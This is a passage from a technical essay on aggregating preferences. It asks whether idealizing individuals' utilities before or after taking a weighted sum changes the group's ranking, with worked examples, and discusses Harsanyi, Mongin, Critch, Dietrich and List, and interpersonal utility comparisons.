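The group's ranking stays the same too. d'Aspremont and Mongin (2008) explain in *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* that a weighted sum ranks everything as before when we multiply all utilities by the same positive number and add a separate constant for each person. They also prove that if a planner ranks lists of people's utilities, the ranking ignores all such changes exactly when it satisfies the vNM independence condition. For increasing pointwise maps, then, the order of the two steps is irrelevant only when idealization makes no difference, which excludes any case where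 reflection improves people's preferences.

In *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, Caradonna and Raines (2026) arrive at the same formula by asking when utilities share a unit. They call utilities comparable if some kind of transfer raises everyone's utility by the same amount, wherever each person starts. For example, one unit of a good might take Ann from 3 to 4 and Bob from 5 to 6. If we triple Ann's utilities, the same good raises her utility by 3 and Bob's by 1. If we instead square both people's utilities, it raises Ann's by 7, from 9 to 16, and Bob's by 11, from 25 to 36.

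Caradonna and Raines prove that smooth, strictly increasing formulas whose slope is never zero keep every comparable profile comparable only if they share one slope, though their constants may differ. A designer who starts with utilities in a common unit therefore risks losing that unit under any such pointwise idealization that doesn't commute with addition.

### Idealizations that can reorder outcomes

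Most of what people hope for from reflection is beyond a pointwise map. If Ann comes to see that A would be a mistake, she should lower A in particular, and leave alone any other outcome that also happens to be worth 10 to her. To allow this, we can treat an idealization as an operator *T*ᵢ, which takes a person's whole utility function and returns another. With finitely many outcomes, it turns one list of numbers into another list, and the new number for A can depend on the old numbers for B and C. Let *T*₀ be the operator that idealizes the social utility function. The two orders give the same social utilities when

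*T*₀(*w*₁*u*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*u*ₙ) = *w*₁*T*₁(*u*₁) + … + *w*ₙ*T*ₙ(*u*ₙ)

Suppose that this holds for every possible profile, with at least two people and fixed positive weights. Suppose also that each *T*ᵢ depends only on person *i*'s own utility function, and that *T*₀ is continuous, so that small changes in the social utilities never make its result jump. Then

*T*ᵢ(*u*) = *Lu* + *d*ᵢ

for every person. Here *L* is a linear map, which means that *L*(*u* + *v*) = *Lu* + *Lv* and that multiplying *u* by any number multiplies *Lu* by the same number. Everyone has the same *L*. Each *d*ᵢ is a fixed list of additions, with one number for each outcome. These lists can differ between people, but they can't depend on what anyone wants at present. The social operator applies the same *L* and adds the weighted sum of everyone's additions.

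The proof is the same as for pointwise maps, with lists in place of numbers. Suppose everyone except person *i* is indifferent between all outcomes and assigns 0 to each. The total is then *w*ᵢ*u*ᵢ, and the condition requires *T*₀(*w*ᵢ*u*ᵢ) to equal *w*ᵢ*T*ᵢ(*u*ᵢ) plus a fixed list that comes from the other people. So each person's operator is the same as *T*₀, apart from the weight and a fixed list. Substituting these operators into the condition shows that *T*₀ minus its value when everyone is indifferent is an additive map, meaning that applying it to a sum gives the sum of the results. Leonetti and Schwaiger give a short proof of this step that uses only the basic rules of addition. Continuity then makes this map linear.

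Each addition *d*ᵢ equals *T*ᵢ(0), because *L* turns a list of zeros into a list of zeros. It is the utility function person *i* would have after reflection if they had started out indifferent to everything.

Unlike the pointwise maps that commute, these operators can change what people want. Suppose that, for both Ann and Bob, reflection replaces the number for A with the average of their present numbers for A and C. Bob also comes to recognize a reason in favour of A that is worth 3 to him whatever else he wants. With equal weights, we get:

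| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann now | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Bob now | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| **Sum now** | **10** | **11** | **10** |
| Ann after reflection | 5 | 6 | 0 |
| Bob after reflection | 8 | 5 | 10 |
| **Sum after reflection** | **13** | **11** | **10** |

Ann now ranks B above A, Bob ranks A above B, and the group's choice has moved from B to A. The group-first order gives the same totals. The present totals for A and C are both 10, so their average is 10, and adding Bob's 3 brings A to 13, with B at 11 and C at 10. Learning a shared fact, such as that A has an even chance of turning into C, produces a common linear part of this kind.

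The additions are awkward for the group-first order, though, because idealizing the total correctly requires first working out part of Bob's individual idealization, namely that he would add 3 to A. The additions also make the choice of scale matter even for one person, since Bob's preferences after reflection depend on which of two equivalent utility functions we start with. His present preferences could equally be represented by utilities of 0, 10 and 20 for A, B and C. Averaging A with C and adding 3 would then give him 13, 10 and 20, which puts A 30% of the way from B to C, compared with 60% in the table.

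This happens because doubling *u* doubles *Lu* but leaves *d*ᵢ unchanged. An operator of this form that depends only on preferences must either add the same number to every outcome's utility, which has no effect, or ignore the person's present preferences.

Requiring equal numbers is also a little stricter than requiring the same ranking, because multiplying the idealized total by a positive number leaves its ranking unchanged. If reflection led everyone to the same preferences wherever they started, summing before or after idealizing could produce that shared ranking even if people's intensities changed by very different amounts. The theorem is about the harder case in which people may still disagree after reflection.

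### Two meanings of "affine"

In the statement "the two orders agree if idealization is affine", the word "affine" could describe a formula for single numbers, *f*(*r*) = *ar* + *b*, or an operator on whole utility functions, *T*(*u*) = *Lu* + *d*. A formula like *f* with a positive slope never changes a person's preferences, so a condition that permits only such formulas permits no real idealization. The operator *T* can reorder outcomes, as it did for Ann and Bob, so "affine" must refer to operators if we want to use the condition to determine which real changes of mind are compatible with adding.

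Even then, the short version leaves out the requirement that everyone share the same *L*. If reflection triples Ann's utilities and leaves Bob's unchanged, both idealizations are affine in either sense, but idealizing before summing still gives a different result from summing before idealizing.

### Different slopes

Suppose reflection multiplies Ann's utilities by *a* and Bob's by *b*, both positive. As before, A overtakes B in the individual-first order once *a* is more than 1.25 times *b*.

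The full rankings differ whenever the slopes do. A and C both have a present total of 10, so a pointwise idealization of the total must give them equal values, but their individual-first totals, 10*a* and 10*b*, are equal only if *a* = *b*. With slopes of 1.1 and 1, the individual-first totals for A, B and C are 11, 11.6 and 10. B wins in both orders, so someone who checked only the winner would miss the disagreement over A and C.

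Using a different operator on the total can't remove the problem. In a second profile, Ann and Bob exchange utility functions, so Ann has 0, 5 and 10 and Bob has 10, 6 and 0. The present totals are still 10, 11 and 10. If reflection triples Ann's utilities, the individual-first totals are 30, 23 and 10 in the original profile and 10, 21 and 30 in the second. *T*₀ has the same input in both cases, so it can't return both answers. The total doesn't show whose utilities were whose, which matters when the slopes differ.

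### Squaring everyone's numbers

Applying the same formula to everyone's utilities is not enough either. Suppose all utilities are nonnegative and reflection squares them, which leaves each person's ranking of sure outcomes unchanged.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's utilities squared | 100 | 36 | 0 |
| Bob's utilities squared | 0 | 25 | 100 |
| **Individual-first: sum of the squares** | **100** | **61** | **100** |
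| **Group-first: square of the sum** | **100** | **121** | **100** |

Depending on whether we sum or idealize first, B is either the best outcome or the worst. Idealization doesn't change how Ann and Bob rank A, B and C, but it makes them both more willing to gamble. Ann was indifferent between B and a gamble with a 60% chance of A and a 40% chance of C. Now a 36% chance of A is enough. Bob needed a 50% chance of C, with A otherwise, to give up B, and now he needs only 25%.

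When outcomes are amounts of money, economists often describe such attitudes with the Arrow–Pratt measure of risk aversion, calculated from the curvature of a vNM utility function. d’Aspremont and Mongin point out that only positive affine transformations leave this measure unchanged. For someone whose utility equals the amount of money *m*, the usual version of the measure is 0. Squaring that utility changes the measure to −1/*m*, and the negative sign indicates a taste for risk.

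A shared change in attitudes to risk can make the two orders disagree, even though it favours neither Ann nor Bob. B is a compromise that gives both of them something in the middle, and people who like to gamble put less value on the middle. After reflection, they both prefer a coin toss between A and C, which is worth 50 to each of them, to B, which is worth 36 to Ann and 25 to Bob. The individual-first order also ranks the coin toss above B, by 100 to 61. The group-first order ranks B above the coin toss, by 121 to 100, against their unanimous idealized preference. No positive weights on the idealized utilities could reproduce that ranking. Reproducing the group-first values takes a weight of about −0.54 for each person, together with a constant.

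This failure is worse than the one with different slopes, because there the group-first choice was consistent with *some* positive weights on the idealized utilities, and here it is consistent with none. Squaring the total makes the group risk-seeking about the total, which does not reproduce its members' risk-seeking about their own utilities.

Squaring also depends on where we put the zero. If we add 10 to all of Ann's present utilities, her present preferences stay the same, but the squares become 400, 256 and 100, and the chance of A that she requires after squaring becomes 52% instead of 36%. Squaring everyone's utilities therefore has no definite effect on their preferences until we choose a zero for each person.

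If we multiplied people's utilities instead of adding them, squaring before or after would give the same result, because the product of two squares is the square of the product. For Ann and Bob, both orders would give 0, 900 and 0. Aczél describes a similar case in production, where functions that multiply powers of the inputs are compatible with aggregation by multiplication but not by addition. Someone who wants reflection to change attitudes to risk could try giving up the sum, but Harsanyi's argument would no longer support the way they combine utilities.

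### When Ann and Bob influence each other

So far, each person's idealized utilities have depended only on their own present utilities. But Yudkowsky wanted people to influence one another as they reflect, and the theorem about operators doesn't apply directly in that case. Suppose that after Ann and Bob talk, Ann's utility for each outcome is 0.8 times her own present utility plus 0.2 times Bob's, while Bob's is 0.4 times Ann's present utility plus 0.6 times his own.

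| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann after talking | 8 | 5.8 | 2 |
| Bob after talking | 4 | 5.4 | 6 |
| **Sum after talking** | **12** | **11.2** | **8** |

With equal weights, A wins on idealized utilities, although B wins on present ones. Ann's present utilities have a weight of 0.8 in her own idealized utilities and 0.4 in Bob's, for a total of 1.2. Bob's have a weight of 0.2 in Ann's idealized utilities and 0.6 in his own, for a total of 0.8. Equal weights on the idealized utilities therefore amount to weights of 0.6 and 0.4 on the present ones. Ann's present utilities get more weight because Bob has moved further towards her than she has towards him.

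For some weights, adding before the conversation gives the same totals as adding after it. If Ann's weight is *p* and Bob's is *q*, adding after the conversation puts a weight of 0.8*p* + 0.4*q* on Ann's present utilities. For this to equal *p*, we need 0.4*q* = 0.2*p*, so Ann's weight has to be twice Bob's. With weights of 2/3 and 1/3, the totals are about 6.7, 5.7 and 3.3 either way. Up to a common factor, no other weights work for every profile.

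These weights also describe where a longer conversation would lead. If Ann and Bob repeat the same step, weighting their final utilities equally is the same as weighting their original utilities 0.64 and 0.36 after two rounds, and about 0.66 and 0.34 after three. In the long run, both adopt 2/3 of Ann's original utilities plus 1/3 of Bob's. They then agree completely, so how we weight them no longer matters, but Ann has had twice as much influence on the result as Bob.

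Influence is compatible with equal weights if it is symmetric, for example if two people each move 0.2 of the way towards the other. With more people, the test is still whether the total amount of each person's present utility function in the weighted sum of everybody's idealized ones is proportional to that person's original weight. A designer who wants equal weights to survive reflection therefore has to consider who persuades whom, as well as whether the persuasion is reasonable.

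### Agreement at a single profile

We require agreement for all profiles, even though an AI that serves an actual population has only one profile of present preferences to deal with. In any single profile, agreement is trivial because we can define the idealized total to be whatever the individual-first order produces there. The condition constrains the procedure only because different profiles can have the same total, as when Ann and Bob exchange utility functions, and the designer usually has to choose a procedure without knowing which profile will occur.

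Agreement in one profile can also depend on a coincidence. Suppose Ann's utilities for three outcomes are 10, 5 and 0, and Dan's are 0, 2 and 4. Dan's preferences are exactly opposed to Ann's, but his utility differences are 0.4 times as large. The present totals are 10, 7 and 4. If reflection triples Ann's utilities, the totals become 30, 17 and 4, which are evenly spaced in the same order, so the group still ranks every lottery as before. If reflection triples Dan's utilities instead, the totals become 10, 11 and 12, which reverses the group's ranking.

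Two people with the same preferences are a more robust case, because multiplying either person's utilities by any positive number doesn't change the group's ranking. When two people's preferences are neither the same nor exact opposites, different slopes always change the group's ranking of some lotteries.

### Weights that compensate

If we know the slopes, we can choose weights that undo them. Suppose reflection turns *u*ᵢ into *a*ᵢ*u*ᵢ + *b*ᵢ, with a positive slope *a*ᵢ for each person. In the individual-first sum, replace each weight *w*ᵢ with *w*ᵢ/*a*ᵢ. The slope cancels:

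(*w*ᵢ/*a*ᵢ)(*a*ᵢ*u*ᵢ + *b*ᵢ) = *w*ᵢ*u*ᵢ + *w*ᵢ*b*ᵢ/*a*ᵢ

The last term is the same for every outcome, so the weighted sum ranks outcomes as the group does now. This is why a weight of 1/3 cancelled the tripling of Ann's utilities. Weights of *w*ᵢ/*a*ᵢ also work if each person's slope multiplies a common linear part, so that *T*ᵢ(*u*) = *a*ᵢ*Lu* + *d*ᵢ. These weights then preserve the changes of mind in *L* and remove only the differences in slope. They also divide each person's additions by the slope, so the group-first order has to use the divided additions.

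Weights can also compensate for mutual influence. After Ann and Bob's conversation, weights of 1/2 for Ann and 3/2 for Bob restore the totals of 10, 11 and 10, but this gives Bob three times Ann's weight. If the conversation had led Bob to give Ann's present utilities more weight than his own, while Ann still gave them more weight than Bob did, Ann's compensating weight would have been negative.

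Squaring has no such remedy, because it gives a person different slopes between different options. From C to B, Ann's present utility rises by 6 and its square by 36, a slope of 6. From B to A, her present utility rises by 4 and its square by 64, a slope of 16, so no single weight can cancel both slopes.

Compensating weights depend on the utility functions that reflection produces, so they are not fixed like the weights d'Aspremont and Mongin derive. Their version of Harsanyi's theorem holds everyone's preferences constant, lets the vNM functions that represent those preferences vary, and applies one set of weights to all of these representations.

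The formula *w*ᵢ/*a*ᵢ also requires a value for the slope *a*ᵢ, which people's choices between lotteries can't determine. The slopes have to come from some other standard, such as a normalization, which fixes each person's scale from features of that person's own utility function.

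## Does learning the same facts keep everyone's weight the same?

If reflection only teaches people facts and everyone assigns the same probabilities, we need no compensating weights. People learn more about where their options lead, but nobody comes to want any final result more or less strongly. When people start with different beliefs, however, learning the same fact can change how much each of them counts.

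### Learning that A may lead to C

Suppose Ann and Bob expect each of three options, A, B and C, to deliver exactly what it promises. They then learn that choosing A leads to C half the time. Their utilities for the final results don't change, so each now values choosing A at the average of their own old utilities for A and C.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann before learning | 10 | 6 | 0 |
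| Bob before learning | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| **Sum before learning** | **10** | **11** | **10** |
| Ann after learning | 5 | 6 | 0 |
| Bob after learning | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| **Sum after learning** | **10** | **11** | **10** |

Ann used to rank A above B, and now she ranks B above A. The group-first order gives the same totals.

The totals stay the same only because A and C were tied. If Ann has a weight of 2 and Bob a weight of 1, the totals for A, B and C are 20, 17 and 10 before learning, so A wins. Afterwards they are 15, 17 and 10, so B wins. Learning can therefore change the group's choice too, and the result is the same whether we add the weighted utilities before or after it.

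The same goes for any fact, as long as people share the same probabilities both before and after learning it. The fact then changes everyone's expected utilities by the same linear map and adds no person-specific terms, so it meets the general condition for the two orders to agree. The weights also keep their meaning if nobody rescales Ann's utilities because her best option is now worth 6 instead of 10.

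### When people start with different beliefs

Let *E* be a fact that everyone will learn, such as that it rained on Monday, and let *p*ᵢ(*E*) be the probability that person *i* gave to *E* beforehand. Person *i*'s expected utility for an option *f* has two parts, one for the case where *E* is true and one for the case where it is false:

*V*ᵢ(*f*) = *p*ᵢ(*E*) *V*ᵢ(*f* | *E*) + (1 − *p*ᵢ(*E*)) *V*ᵢ(*f* | not *E*)

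Here *V*ᵢ(*f* | *E*) is the option's expected utility to person *i* once they know that *E* is true. In the individual-first order, everyone learns *E*, and we add the results:

*w*₁*V*₁(*f* | *E*) + … + *w*ₙ*V*ₙ(*f* | *E*)

In the group-first order, we add the original expected utilities and then apply the news to the total. What an option would have given us without *E* no longer matters, so we drop those terms. This leaves

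*w*₁*p*₁(*E*)*V*₁(*f* | *E*) + … + *w*ₙ*p*ₙ(*E*)*V*ₙ(*f* | *E*)

Each person's weight is now multiplied by the probability that person gave to *E*. These probabilities differ from person to person, so dividing the total by one number wouldn't cancel them out.

Suppose Ann gave rain a probability of 0.1, Bob gave it 0.9, and the weather doesn't affect how much either of them values A, B or C. If their weights start out equal, then after it rains they are still 1 to 1 in the individual-first order but 1 to 9 in the group-first order.

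| After rain | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual-first, weights 1 and 1 | 10 | 11 | 10 |
| Group-first, weights 0.1 and 0.9 | 1 | 5.1 | 9 |

The group-first order now selects C, Bob's favourite, although the rain has nothing to do with any of the three options. In dry weather the factors would have been 0.9 and 0.1, and the group would have chosen A.

Small differences in accuracy compound. If Bob gives a probability of 0.6 to what happens each day and Ann gives it 0.5, the ratio of his weight to hers grows by a factor of 1.2 a day, and after 20 days it is about 38 times what it was at the start. Even if Ann and Bob then learned the whole truth and agreed about every fact, their weights in the group-first order would still depend on how likely each of them had originally thought the actual course of events. We can't tell from Ann's own choices which order treats her correctly, just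 as we couldn't when reflection tripled her utilities.

### A bet that both would accept

Ann and Bob would both ask for the extra factor in advance, even though it may look like a mistake. The group-first order amounts to a plan to choose C if it rains and A if it doesn't. Before Monday, Ann is 90% sure the plan will give her A, so she expects a utility of 9 from it. Bob is 90% sure it will give him C, so he also expects 9. The individual-first order chooses B whatever the weather, which would give Ann only 6 and Bob only 5.

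In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) proves a general version of this for two players choosing a policy for a machine that will observe the world and act for both of them. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy gives both players a higher expected utility by their own beliefs. Every Pareto-optimal policy starts from some pair of weights and multiplies each player's weight by the probability that player gave to the machine's observations.

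The proof treats the weights as the probabilities of two imaginary worlds. With probability *w*₁, the world works as the first player believes and only the first player's utility counts. With probability *w*₂, the same is true of the second player. Maximizing the weighted sum of the players' expected utilities is then the same as maximizing expected utility across both worlds. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, multiplies each world's probability by the probability of the observations in that world. When the players share all their beliefs, the observations are equally likely in both worlds, so the weights stay fixed, as Harsanyi's do.

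Critch illustrates the theorem with a robot that divides a cake. Its two owners each value a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. One is 90% sure the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and the other is 90% sure it will look green. If the robot gives the whole cake to whoever guessed the colour correctly, each owner expects 27, compared with 20 from an even split. No fixed pair of weights leads to this policy.

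This is a serious argument for the group-first order, since an individual-first designer would turn down a plan that everyone prefers. But Ann and Bob can't both be right about the rain. The bet gives 10 to one of them and 0 to the other in any weather, for a total of 10, while B has a total of 11, so B would have the higher total whatever probability of rain they came to share. The same is true for the robot's owners, because the bet always produces a total of 30 and the even split produces 40.

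Critch assumes that the players know each other's beliefs and still disagree, and points out that a player who suspects the other has better evidence should reconsider. Under that assumption, multiplying the weights is a reasonable way to settle a bet that people knowingly made. It is harder to defend as part of an idealization, because it divides influence according to the beliefs that idealization was supposed to correct.

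### Mongin's impossibility and spurious unanimity

The group-first order has a deeper problem when beliefs differ, because the total may not describe an agent who could learn anything in the ordinary sense. Ann and Bob's total ranks C first in rainy weather and A first in dry weather, but a single agent with one utility function for A, B and C would rank them the same way in both.

Mongin showed in 1995 that this is unavoidable. His theorem uses Leonard Savage's theory, in which a person's preferences among uncertain prospects determine both their probabilities and their utilities. Mongin and Pivato state the theorem for two people. Suppose both people and the social observer satisfy Savage's axioms, the social ranking respects unanimous preferences, and the two people agree about at least one pair of prospects. Then if the two people's utility functions differ, their probabilities must be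 identical.

Unanimity forces the social ranking to be a weighted sum of the two people's expected utilities, with weights *w*₁ and *w*₂, as in Harsanyi's theorem. In each state of the world, each person's utility is then weighted by *w*₁ or *w*₂ times the probability that person gives to the state. One social utility function can fit every state only if the ratio of these two products is always the same. Because each person's probabilities add up to 1, this requires the two people to give every state the same probability. The ratio wouldn't matter if they had the same utility function.

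If the observer's utilities could depend on the state, the observer could follow the weighted sum. Mongin and Pivato object that the observer's preferences would then no longer determine a unique set of probabilities. Savage's sure-thing principle says that a choice between two prospects shouldn't depend on states in which they give the same result. Giving up this principle isn't enough to remove the conflict, which remains even if we require only that a prospect is better when its result is better in every state.

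Mongin came to doubt the premise that unanimous preferences should be respected. He called a unanimous preference spurious when people disagree about both facts and values, and the two disagreements cancel out. Ann and Bob's bet on the weather is an example. In another, from Mongin and Pivato, a prospect gives one person 20 and the other −10 in one state, and the reverse in the other state. Each person assigns a probability of 0.6 to the state that favours them, so both expect 8 and prefer the prospect to a certain 0.

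A spurious preference isn't always a bad guide, though. The prospect in that example gives a total of 10 in either state, so a planner who adds utilities would accept it whatever the probabilities are. The same planner would refuse Ann and Bob's bet. The unanimity is spurious because at least one person's reason for agreeing is mistaken, so the group needs a better reason than their agreement.

Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler proposed in 2004 that unanimity should count only when the prospects depend on events to which everyone gives the same probability. The social utility function is then a weighted sum of individual utilities, and the social probabilities are a weighted average of individual probabilities. But people can agree on a probability for incompatible reasons. In an example from Mongin and Pivato, two people initially give three states probabilities of 0.49, 0.02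 and 0.49. One person learns that the third state is false, and the other learns that the first is false. Both now give the middle state a probability of about 0.04, and so does any average of their beliefs, although their combined evidence proves that the middle state is the true one.

This particular problem is solved if each person learns everything the other knows, since both would then be certain of the middle state. Similarly, Pivato, in *Bayesian social aggregation with accumulating evidence*, applies the unanimity condition only to preferences that remain stable in the long run as people update on new evidence. He proves that even this limited condition makes the social planner a utilitarian.

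### Pooling beliefs separately

Mongin's theorem suggests combining beliefs and utilities separately. We could add people's utilities for outcomes with fixed weights, combine their probabilities into one set, and calculate the group's expected utilities from the two. Ann's poor weather forecast would then reduce the weight of her forecasts but not of her preferences. However, for the group's expected utilities to be the same whether we combine before or after people learn the facts, the combined probabilities must also be the same either way.

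Yang (2024), in *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation*, doubts that aggregation should always commute with learning. Two experts advise a decision-maker about a disease outbreak. The first gives a probability of 0.9 to no outbreak and 0.1 to a mild one, and the second is certain of a severe one. Both then learn that there is an outbreak, so the first becomes certain that it is mild and the second remains certain that it is severe. If we average their updated beliefs, each possibility gets 1/2. If we average their original beliefs and then rule out "no outbreak", the mild outbreak gets 1/11 and the severe one gets 10/11.

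The second answer uses the fact that one expert gave the outbreak only a 10% chance, which is a good reason to trust that expert less. Yang therefore requires the two orders to agree only when the experts gave the same probability to every state that the news rules out. The experts then also gave the news the same probability, so it is no reason to trust one of them more than another. This weaker requirement, two unanimity conditions and the sure-thing principle all hold exactly when the decision-maker takes a weighted average with fixed weights. Requiring agreement in every case leads to a dictatorship, in which the decision-maker always adopts one particular expert's beliefs.

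Part of this carries over to sums of expected utilities. The weights stay the same exactly when the factors *p*ᵢ(*E*) are equal, so Ann and Bob keep equal weights after any news to which they had assigned the same probability, even if they disagree about everything else. Yang's reason for accepting different answers in other cases doesn't carry over, because his experts differ only in their beliefs. A bad prediction is evidence against a person's other predictions, but not evidence that their wishes matter less.

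Another method of combining beliefs always commutes with learning. Log-linear pooling, also called geometric pooling, raises each person's probability for a state to a power, multiplies the results, and rescales them so that they add up to 1:

*p*(*s*) ∝ *p*₁(*s*)^α₁ × … × *p*ₙ(*s*)^αₙ

The powers α₁, …, αₙ are weights that add up to 1. When people learn *E*, each person divides their probabilities for the remaining states by their own *p*ᵢ(*E*). In an average, these different divisors change the proportions between states, but in a product they combine into a single constant, which the final rescaling removes. Roche (2019) reports in *Composite Bayesian inference* that this is the only such rule in which the group's probability for an outcome depends only on individual probabilities for that outcome, apart from the rescaling.

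*Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (Dietrich 2021) extends the result to groups whose members also have different utilities. In one example, two gentlemen are deciding whether to fight a duel. The first values winning at 1 and losing at −5, and the second values winning at 1 and losing at 0. Both value not fighting at 0. The first is 85% sure that he is stronger and would win. The second is 70% sure that he would win because he has a better weapon, and gives 15% each to being stronger and to being weaker. Both therefore want to fight.

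They then learn that the second gentleman has no better weapon. If the group averages utilities and probabilities with equal weights, the duel is worth −0.19 when each man updates before the group averages and 0.08 when the group averages before updating, so the group approves the duel only in the second case. If the group averages utilities but pools beliefs log-linearly, the duel is worth 0.01 in either order.

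Dietrich proves that, for fixed individual utilities, this combination is the only one that satisfies three conditions. Aggregating preferences before or after people learn something must give the same result, small changes in people's preferences mustn't make the group's preferences jump, and the group must respect unanimous indifference when everyone has the same beliefs about everything. The weights on utilities then don't change as beliefs change. In an extension of the theorem that lets utilities vary too, the weights may depend on utilities but still not on beliefs. Under these conditions, everyone's weight therefore stays the same as they learn facts, but may change when reflection changes what they value.

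The drawback is that the group will sometimes overrule everyone. Before the news, both gentlemen want the duel, but the group values it at −0.74. The group can overrule even experts who have the same utilities. Suppose one expert gives three states probabilities of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5, and another gives them 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. Both give the first two states a combined probability of 50%, but log-linear pooling with equal weights makes it 44%. The method can always commute without being a dictatorship because it violates the unanimity conditions that Yang assumes.

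### Yes-or-no judgments

Groups run into a similar difficulty when they vote on propositions. Dietrich and List (2024), in *Dynamically rational judgment aggregation*, consider three people who vote on *p*, on "if *p* then *q*", and on *q*. The three then learn that *p* is true, and each changes as few other judgments as possible.

| Judgments on *p*, "if *p* then *q*", *q* | Before learning *p* | After learning *p* |
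|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | no, no, yes | yes, no, yes |
| Person 2 | no, yes, no | yes, yes, yes |
| Person 3 | no, no, no | yes, no, no |
| **Majority** | **no, no, no** | **yes, no, yes** |

The second person already accepted "if *p* then *q*", so learning *p* leads that person to accept *q*, and now a majority accepts it. If the group instead starts with its original majority judgments and learns *p*, it has no reason to accept *q*. Dietrich and List prove that the problem affects far more than majority voting. When the propositions have connections like these, the two orders can't always agree under any rule that meets five conditions:

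- It accepts every consistent and complete set of individual judgments.
- It doesn't always give the same answer.
- Extra support for an accepted proposition never causes its rejection.
- It doesn't just accept whatever a fixed set of people all accept.
- It decides every proposition by the same standard, using only people's judgments on that proposition.

The theorem covers every method of revising judgments that accepts what one learns, changes nothing if one already accepts it, and preserves consistency and completeness. One way to avoid the result is to drop the last of the five conditions and treat some propositions as premises. The group votes only on *p* and "if *p* then *q*", revises those judgments, and derives its view on *q* from them. If individuals revise their judgments in the same way, revising before voting gives the same result as revising after. In the example, the group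 accepts *p*, rejects "if *p* then *q*", and reaches no verdict on *q*. Dietrich and List acknowledge that this kind of revision can leave judgments incomplete, and that someone who learns a conclusion directly may fail to accept it.

This impossibility concerns yes-or-no judgments, which have no intensities to add, so it doesn't apply to utilities. When everyone shares the same probabilities, adding utilities before or after learning gives the same result, and nobody has to be a dictator. But the premise-based solution has a close counterpart for utilities. If we treat probabilities and the utilities of final results as premises, and the ranking of options as the conclusion, we get the separate pooling that Dietrich recommends.

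### Group rankings that flip

Separate pooling depends on what we count as a final result. In an example from *The Instability of Robust Aggregation* (Hild 2001), a company's directors might give "we build a factory in Europe" a definite utility until someone asks what will happen to the exchange rate. Building the factory then becomes a gamble over more detailed results, and its old utility turns out to have been a mixture of beliefs about those results and their utilities.

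This can reverse a group's ranking, as it does with Ann and Bob's bet. If we treat the bet as a final result, it is worth 9 to each of them, and its total of 18 beats B's 11. If we instead describe it as C in the rain and A otherwise, we have to pool their probabilities of rain, which are 0.1 and 0.9. With equal weights, both averaging and log-linear pooling give 0.5, so the bet's total falls to 10 and B ranks higher.

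Now suppose that B's value is uncertain too, because it depends on whether the trains run. If they do, B is worth 6.5 to Ann and 0.5 to Bob, and if they don't, it is worth 1.5 to Ann and 5.5 to Bob. Ann is 90% sure that they will run and Bob is 90% sure that they won't, so B is still worth 6 to her and 5 to him. But its total is 7 whether or not the trains run, so the bet wins again by 10 to 7, even though neither Ann nor Bob has changed their mind about anything.

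Hild, Jeffrey and Risse call such reversals flipping in *Flipping and ex post aggregation* (2003), and the chapter *Preference Aggregation after Harsanyi* (2010) uses them to derive a further impossibility result. In *Stable Aggregation of Preferences*, Hild shows that any Pareto-optimal rule that pools utilities separately from beliefs is unstable in this way. If the rule also satisfies a version of independence of irrelevant alternatives, the reversals can go on forever. The method that keeps the weights fixed can flip. Adding people's expected utilities avoids flipping, because a finer description leaves each person's expected utility for an option unchanged, but it lets the weights shift with people's predictions.

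Both problems disappear if Ann and Bob share their probabilities, including those for the finer details. The sum of their expected utilities then equals the expected sum of their utilities at every level of description, and news multiplies both weights by the same factor. But giving them the same evidence may not be enough, because people who start with different probabilities can draw different conclusions from it. So a designer who wants learning to leave the weights unchanged must also choose the probabilities the idealized people start from.

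## If utility has no natural unit, what could it mean for reflection to change its scale?

If people share the same probabilities, everyone's weight stays fixed as they learn facts. But reflection may also change what people care about, and then we need to know whether it has changed the scale of their utilities.

Tripling Ann's utilities for A, B and C, from 10, 6 and 0 to 30, 18 and 0, changes none of her choices between lotteries over them. If reflection had instead raised only B, from 6 to 9, her choices would change. She would require a 90% chance of A (with C otherwise) to give up B, where before she required 60%. To say that tripling all three utilities has changed Ann's scale, we must therefore compare them with something outside her own ranking of those lotteries.

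In this respect, comparing Ann with her later self is like comparing her with Bob. Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, point out that we could divide a person whose preferences change fundamentally into "preference-slices", so that a method for comparing different people would also compare one person's slices. They distinguish comparisons of levels, such as whether Ann is better off than Bob, from comparisons of units, such as whether Ann gains more from a change than Bob loses, and a sum requires only comparisons of units.

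### The sceptic's answer

Some economists would say the question has no answer. Lionel Robbins argued in the 1930s that comparing two people's satisfactions requires a value judgment that observation can't supply. Kenneth Arrow rejected such comparisons in the 1951 book that made his impossibility theorem famous. Caradonna and Raines quote a later interview in which Arrow said he would like to be a utilitarian but didn't know where the utilities would come from: "I have no objection to adding them up if there's something to add."

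A sceptic would say that utilities of 10, 6 and 0 represent the same preferences as 30, 18 and 0, so tripling Ann's utilities changes only how her preferences are described. The sceptic can still say that reflection reversed Ann's ranking of two outcomes, or moved B closer to A. But on this view, there is no fact about whether Ann has the same weight before and after reflection. A designer would have to choose new weights for the idealized utilities, and no choice would count as keeping the old ones.

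Scepticism about comparing utility between people is hard to accept. Greaves and Lederman describe a man called Donald who gives $5 towards a mosquito net for a child in a malarial region, because he firmly believes that the child gains far more than he loses. A sceptic has to deny that there is any fact about whether the child gains more. Greaves and Lederman add that economists who try to avoid such comparisons end up making them. These economists usually check whether the winners from a policy could compensate the losers, which in effect assumes that an extra dollar does everyone the same amount of good.

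Harsanyi thought his argument for a weighted sum would survive even if the sceptics were right. As Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain, he drew an analogy with probability. A rational person must act as if they assigned probabilities to events, even when the evidence doesn't supply any, and a rational planner must act as if they compared people's utilities. Philosophers still dispute whether the theorem implicitly presupposes real comparisons, or even proves that they exist. In *Aggregation Without Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-Being* (2022), Nebel argues that it does neither.

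McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2020), in *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility*, separate two of Harsanyi's results. The theorem about a weighted sum doesn't explicitly require interpersonal comparisons, but the theorem about an unweighted sum starts from utilities that already reflect them. So we can't use either theorem to determine whether Ann's scale has tripled.

### Preferences about being someone else

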